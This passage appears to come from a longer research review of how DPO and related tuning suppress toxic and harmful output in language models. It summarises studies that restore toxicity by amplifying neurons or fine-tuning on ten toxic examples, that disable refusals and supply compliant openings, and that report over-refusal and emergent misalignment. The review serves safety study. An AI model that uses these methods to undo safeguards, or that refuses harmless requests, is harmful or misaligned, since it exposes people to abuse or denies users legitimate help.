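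Toxicity tests don't penalize a model for refusing harmless requests. Such a refusal contains no abuse, so a safety classifier marks it as safe. In *TriEval* (2026), four models from different companies refused every adversarial prompt, and the refusals quoted in the paper received toxicity scores of 0.05. Those scores show that the models declined, but not how civil their answers would have been. The rejection-sampling models of 2022 also looked safe partly because they were evasive.

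When a model refuses a request for abuse, the person who would have been the target is still better off. But a test should report how often the model refused harmful and harmless prompts, along with the toxicity of the answers it gave. Without those figures, a model that answers civilly can have the same score as one that avoids answering.

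## What changes inside the network

Refusal can't explain every fall in toxicity, and researchers who have looked inside tuned models disagree about what else changes. Tuning might bypass the parts of the network that produce abuse, adjust nearly every part slightly, or concentrate the ability to do harm in a few parameters. This matters for red teaming because attackers may be able to recover any ability that tuning leaves in place.

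### How a neuron adds to toxicity

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. It represents the token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Much of what each layer adds comes from its neurons. The final list determines the probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers.

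Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$, which is what it writes. For a residual stream $x$, the neurons in one layer add

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero.

To find out where toxicity appears in the stream, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream and predicts whether the text is toxic:

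$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{x} + b)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the residual stream averaged over the text, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The vector $w$ is the direction the probe learns to associate with toxicity.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the probe's direction is $(1, 0)$, so the first number measures toxicity. A stream of $(1, 2)$ reaches a neuron with key $(0, 1)$ and value $(0.6, 0.1)$. The activation is about 2, so the neuron adds $(1.2, 0.2)$ and the toxicity reading rises from 1 to 2.2. If tuning changes the earlier layers so that the stream arrives as $(1, 0)$, the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. The neuron's key and value haven't changed, so it would raise the toxicity reading again if the stream returned to $(1, 2)$.

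### Toxic neurons that survive tuning

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 medium that promote toxic words. They trained a probe on about 562,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these neurons made swear words more likely, another made words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely, and a third did the same for sexual terms. Subtracting just one of these value vectors from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors influence what the model writes.

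The researchers then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while steered along the probe's direction. On 1,199 prompts that draw extremely toxic text, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Li, Yong and Bach's multilingual experiment used the same number of pairs, and apparently the same data.

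DPO barely changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared the parameters before and after training, including the toxic value vectors, and found cosine similarities above 0.99 for all of them, where 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction. But the toxic neurons' activations fell, because the residual stream that reached them had shifted. Tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers had together moved the stream away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues describe this as a learned bypass, and they suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model encourages such small, scattered changes.

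In one test, multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the tuned model raised its toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above the original model's. The tuned model still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This result shows that DPO did not erase GPT-2's ability to write abuse. It is weaker evidence about how DPO lowered toxicity, because making seven toxic neurons respond ten times as strongly would probably produce more abuse whatever DPO had done to the rest of the network. To show that toxicity fell because toxic neurons responded less strongly, researchers would have to weaken the same neurons' responses in the original model and check whether toxicity fell as much as it did with DPO.

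### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran that test on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. They trained each model with DPO on the same pairs and measured toxicity with Detoxify. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. In each base model, they fixed a chosen set of neurons at their average post-DPO activations and left everything else unchanged.

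Patching the 256 neurons that best matched the probe in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488. DPO had lowered it to 0.241, so patching these neurons reproduced about 3% of DPO's effect. The share was 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B, 16.5% in Mistral 7B and 24% in GPT-2 medium. The test probably overstates the toxic neurons' contribution, because fixing a neuron at its average also removes any bursts of activity on particular words.

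Most of the effect must therefore come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to toxicity by projecting its output, $m_i v_i$, onto the probe's direction. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less than before, and the rest contributed more. The overall fall in toxicity was the total decrease minus the total increase.

They sorted the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron that points away from toxicity can still add to it if its activation is negative, because this reverses the direction of its value vector. The activations and contributions in the table below are invented, for value vectors with a toxicity component of 0.6 or −0.6. The last column gives each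 group's real share of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose contribution fell.

| Value vector points | Activation, before and after DPO | Contribution to toxicity, before and after | Share in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 0.50, then 0.40 | 0.30, then 0.24 | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | −0.10, then −0.15 | −0.06, then −0.09 | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | 0.50, then 0.60 | −0.30, then −0.36 | 24.6% |
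| Away from toxicity | −0.10, then −0.05 | 0.06, then 0.03 | 25.5% |

Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the base models one after another.

| Neurons patched in the base model | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.545 |
| The 256 that best match the probe | 0.488 | 0.465 |
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 0.488 | 0.407 |
| The same, plus away from toxicity, negative | 0.465 | 0.216 |
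| The same, plus towards toxicity, negative | 0.391 | 0.194 |
| All four groups | 0.278 | 0.139 |
| For comparison: the model after DPO | 0.241 | 0.210 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, patching all four groups reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect. In GPT-2 medium, it lowered toxicity more than DPO did, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted toward toxicity. When the researchers patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in every model.

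The first group in the table contains the neurons that actively write toxicity, which the bypass account emphasises. Patching all of them reproduced only 3% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly 61,000, but 41% in GPT-2 medium, which has about 4,000. The bypass account therefore fits GPT-2 better than the larger models. The training data may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues created the toxic halves of their preference pairs by steering GPT-2 along its own probe's direction, so DPO trained GPT-2 to avoid the same direction that the researchers later used to identify toxic neurons.

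### How much the four groups explain

The four groups result at least partly from how the neurons were sorted. DPO hardly changes the value vectors, so a neuron that points towards toxicity can contribute less to it only if its activation falls, and one that points away only if its activation rises. Sorting neurons by whether their contribution fell therefore guarantees this pattern, even if activations shift at random. In a model where half the activations are positive, such as Llama 3.1 8B, random shifts would also give groups of roughly equal size, and the actual shares are all between 24% and 26%.

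Yang and colleagues' own analysis supports this. The correlation between a neuron's shift in activation and its alignment with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004 in all four models, and they conclude that the shifts are largely random. Patching only the helpful half of a set of random shifts might also lower toxicity. A useful control would apply random shifts of the same size to the base model, keep the ones that reduce the toxicity reading, and compare the result with the patched model. Without this control, the patching experiment shows that many small shifts against the probe's direction are enough to reduce toxicity, but gives less evidence about what DPO in particular does.

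A second experiment supports the same limited conclusion without using any information from the tuned model. Yang and colleagues selected 55% of neurons by their alignment with the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that would reduce toxicity. This lowered the toxicity score for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.241, the same as DPO. However, it also reduced the model's overlap with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

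The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers split it into separate directions for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual language in GPT-2 medium, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another, so a neuron could belong to different groups for different kinds of abuse.

### How easily toxicity returns

If DPO masks toxicity with small changes all over the network, a little further training should bring some of the toxicity back. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues tested this in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) by training detoxified models on ten toxic examples. DPO had lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.513 to 0.224, and the ten examples raised it to 0.357, undoing almost half of the improvement. For the Gemma 2B base model, DPO had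 lowered the score from 0.486 to 0.244, and the ten examples raised it to 0.304, undoing about a quarter of the improvement.

Training the DPO models on 1,000 non-toxic examples instead gave toxicity scores of 0.237 for GPT-2 medium and 0.304 for Gemma. In Gemma, non-toxic text undid as much of the tuning as toxic text did, which resembles the rise in toxicity that Hawkins and colleagues found after training on Dolly. Hostile prompts raised GPT-2 medium's score much more, to 0.660, well above its level before tuning. These prompts came from an automated search for text that would make the tuned model's internal activations match the original model's.

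Sepahvand and colleagues also tested their own method, which uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but trains on the activations. A small classifier is trained to distinguish toxic continuations from clean ones using the residual stream, while the language model is trained to make them indistinguishable. A separate term keeps the model's predictions on clean text close to those of the original model. After ten toxic examples, the scores rose from 0.206 to 0.294 for GPT-2 medium and from 0.215 to 0.257 for Gemma. The prompt search raised neither model's score by more than 0.002.

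So preference pairs can produce a more durable change than DPO gets from them, and the weakness comes at least partly from DPO's objective. The alternative method doesn't completely erase the model's capacity for toxic output either. When the researchers cancelled the average difference between the tuned and original activations in GPT-2 medium, toxicity rose to 0.308 with their method and 0.315 with DPO.

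They also found that the average size of the change was largest in the neurons that pointed most strongly towards or away from toxicity, and smallest in neutral ones. This U-shaped pattern, which Yang and colleagues' linear correlation can't detect, complicates the description of DPO's shifts as random. DPO may therefore change toxicity-related neurons more than others, even if it doesn't consistently push them in the helpful direction.

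All three studies tuned base models on text continuations, without an SFT stage. Assistants go through much more training, and red teamers usually test them with requests.

### Removing a few parameters from tuned models

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment on assistants. The researchers looked for the parameters that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models need to answer harmful requests, and set those parameters to zero, which engineers call pruning. They began with harmful answers that each model had written after they disabled its refusals. They then scored every parameter $W$ by

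$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

The average is over requests, and the derivative measures how the loss changes as $W$ changes. Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W)$, so a parameter with a strongly negative score helps the model write the harmful answer. In an exaggerated example, a parameter of 0.2 with a derivative of −3 has a score of −0.6. Setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.6, which makes the answer roughly 45% less likely.

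Some of these parameters also matter for ordinary tasks. So the researchers scored every parameter again on harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and removed those with the highest scores from their list. The remaining parameters made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

Pruning them cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average StrongREJECT score from 0.55 to 0.04 when the researchers started the model's answer with a compliant opening. The hardest test combined such openings with disabled refusals and used a separate set of requests. Llama's score there fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models still scored 0.13 and 0.46. With refusals disabled, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text where the originals had given usable answers.

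Three controls make it unlikely that any similar damage would have had the same effect. Pruning random parameters, matched to the originals in number, location and size, had essentially no effect on either harmful answers or ordinary ability. Pruning the next parameters on the ranked list reduced harmfulness less. Using the same method to remove the parameters that mattered most for answering trivia questions damaged both trivia answers and harmful answers, so the method doesn't isolate every ability it targets.

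Pruning also affected other behavior. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%, presumably because safety training covers some financial requests. It could still explain why a request was harmful almost as well as before, but when asked to classify requests, it labeled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

Pruning shows that these tuned models need the removed parameters to give many of their harmful answers, but not that those parameters are enough by themselves, and the researchers don't claim that they are. The result is evidence against the idea that harmful answers use exactly the same parameters as everything else the model does.

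### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

The researchers repeated the pruning on Olmo 3 7B checkpoints to see when this separation appears. They tried many pruning strengths and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness for a given loss of accuracy on trivia questions. The results below are for the Instruct checkpoints, with refusals disabled and a compliant opening supplied.

| Checkpoint | StrongREJECT score before pruning | Reduction, losing at most 5 points of trivia accuracy | Reduction, losing at most 10 points |
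|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% |

Before the researchers disabled refusals, the SFT checkpoint had looked much easier to separate, with pruning giving a reduction of 82.4%. Most of that reduction came from extra refusals, which rose from 46% to 96% after pruning. From the DPO stage onwards, pruning damaged the model's ability to write the harmful answer even when it couldn't refuse.

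This is evidence that later tuning does more than strengthen refusals, but it doesn't mean DPO made Olmo 3 safer. With refusals bypassed, the unpruned DPO checkpoint was as harmful as the SFT checkpoint. Latif and colleagues also found that DPO slightly increased harmful compliance with ordinary requests. DPO seems to have changed which parameters the harmful answers depend on, while leaving the model just as able to give them.

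The checkpoints also do not prove that preference tuning caused the change. Each stage added data and training time as well as a new objective, and the researchers say that identifying the cause would take a controlled experiment. Olmo 3's DPO pairs contrast a large model's answers with a small model's, so it isn't obvious why they would reorganise harmful behaviour in particular. A good comparison would be to run SFT for longer on the preferred answers from the same pairs. If this made harmful answers as easy to prune as DPO did, DPO's objective would not be the explanation.

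A ten-point loss is also large for these checkpoints, which initially answered only 43% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly. The five-point column is the fairer test, and DPO still more than doubled the reduction there.

### Refusal and harmful answers in different places

The same study gives some support to the view that refusal works like a gate. The researchers looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning removed refusals as effectively as pruning across the whole model. Five to seven layers, 11% to 16% of each model, were enough. Removing the ability to give harmful answers required pruning across more layers. It took 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and in the Qwen models, pruning within even half the layers did not reproduce the full effect. This ability depends on very few parameters, but they are scattered through much of the network.

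The pruned parameters don't store the harmful knowledge itself. After training on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models regained most of their ability to give harmful answers, though some of the new answers were formatted as instructions but contained nothing usable. Someone with access to a model's parameters could therefore reverse much of the pruning with little training, as ten toxic examples partly reversed DPO in GPT-2.

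### Whether abuse and harmful help share a mechanism

Yang and colleagues used patching to find which of DPO's changes lowered toxicity, and traced the reduction to about half of all neurons. The pruning study tested which parameters harmful answers depend on, and found about one in 100,000. Both findings can be true because an ability can depend on a few parameters while tuning suppresses it through small changes everywhere else.

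They also measure different behaviour, since one measures abusive wording and the other measures usable help. Yang and colleagues' probes mostly matched swear words, so they would hardly detect polite instructions for a crime.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from an experiment in which the researchers pruned parameters they had identified using only malware requests. Pruning these parameters also reduced the models' ability to write hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had first removed overlapping requests, so similar prompts alone don't explain the transfer. This suggests that a tuned model uses at least some of the same parameters to write malware and to write hate speech on request.

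The common part could still be involved in carrying out forbidden requests rather than in producing abuse specifically. A model that continues a rude sentence from the web isn't following a request, and base models write plenty of abuse even though their harmful answers are much harder to separate from their other abilities. In the Olmo 3 base model, without any attempt to disable refusals, pruning reduced harmful answers by only 47% and lowered trivia accuracy by up to ten points.

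The pruning study also suggests that bad behaviour does not all have one source. Training a model on bad medical or financial advice can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Removing the harmful-answer parameters before this training only occasionally reduced the effect, while removing parameters chosen to target emergent misalignment reduced it in every case.

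None of these studies measured both abusive wording and harmful compliance after the same intervention. Researchers could prune the harmful-answer parameters from a tuned model and measure its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, leaving out refusals and incoherent text. They could also apply Yang and colleagues' small activation changes to an assistant and test whether it became less willing or less able to help with crimes. If each intervention affected only the behaviour it was designed for, developers would need to train against abusive wording and harmful compliance separately, and a low rate of one would be weak evidence of a low rate of the other.
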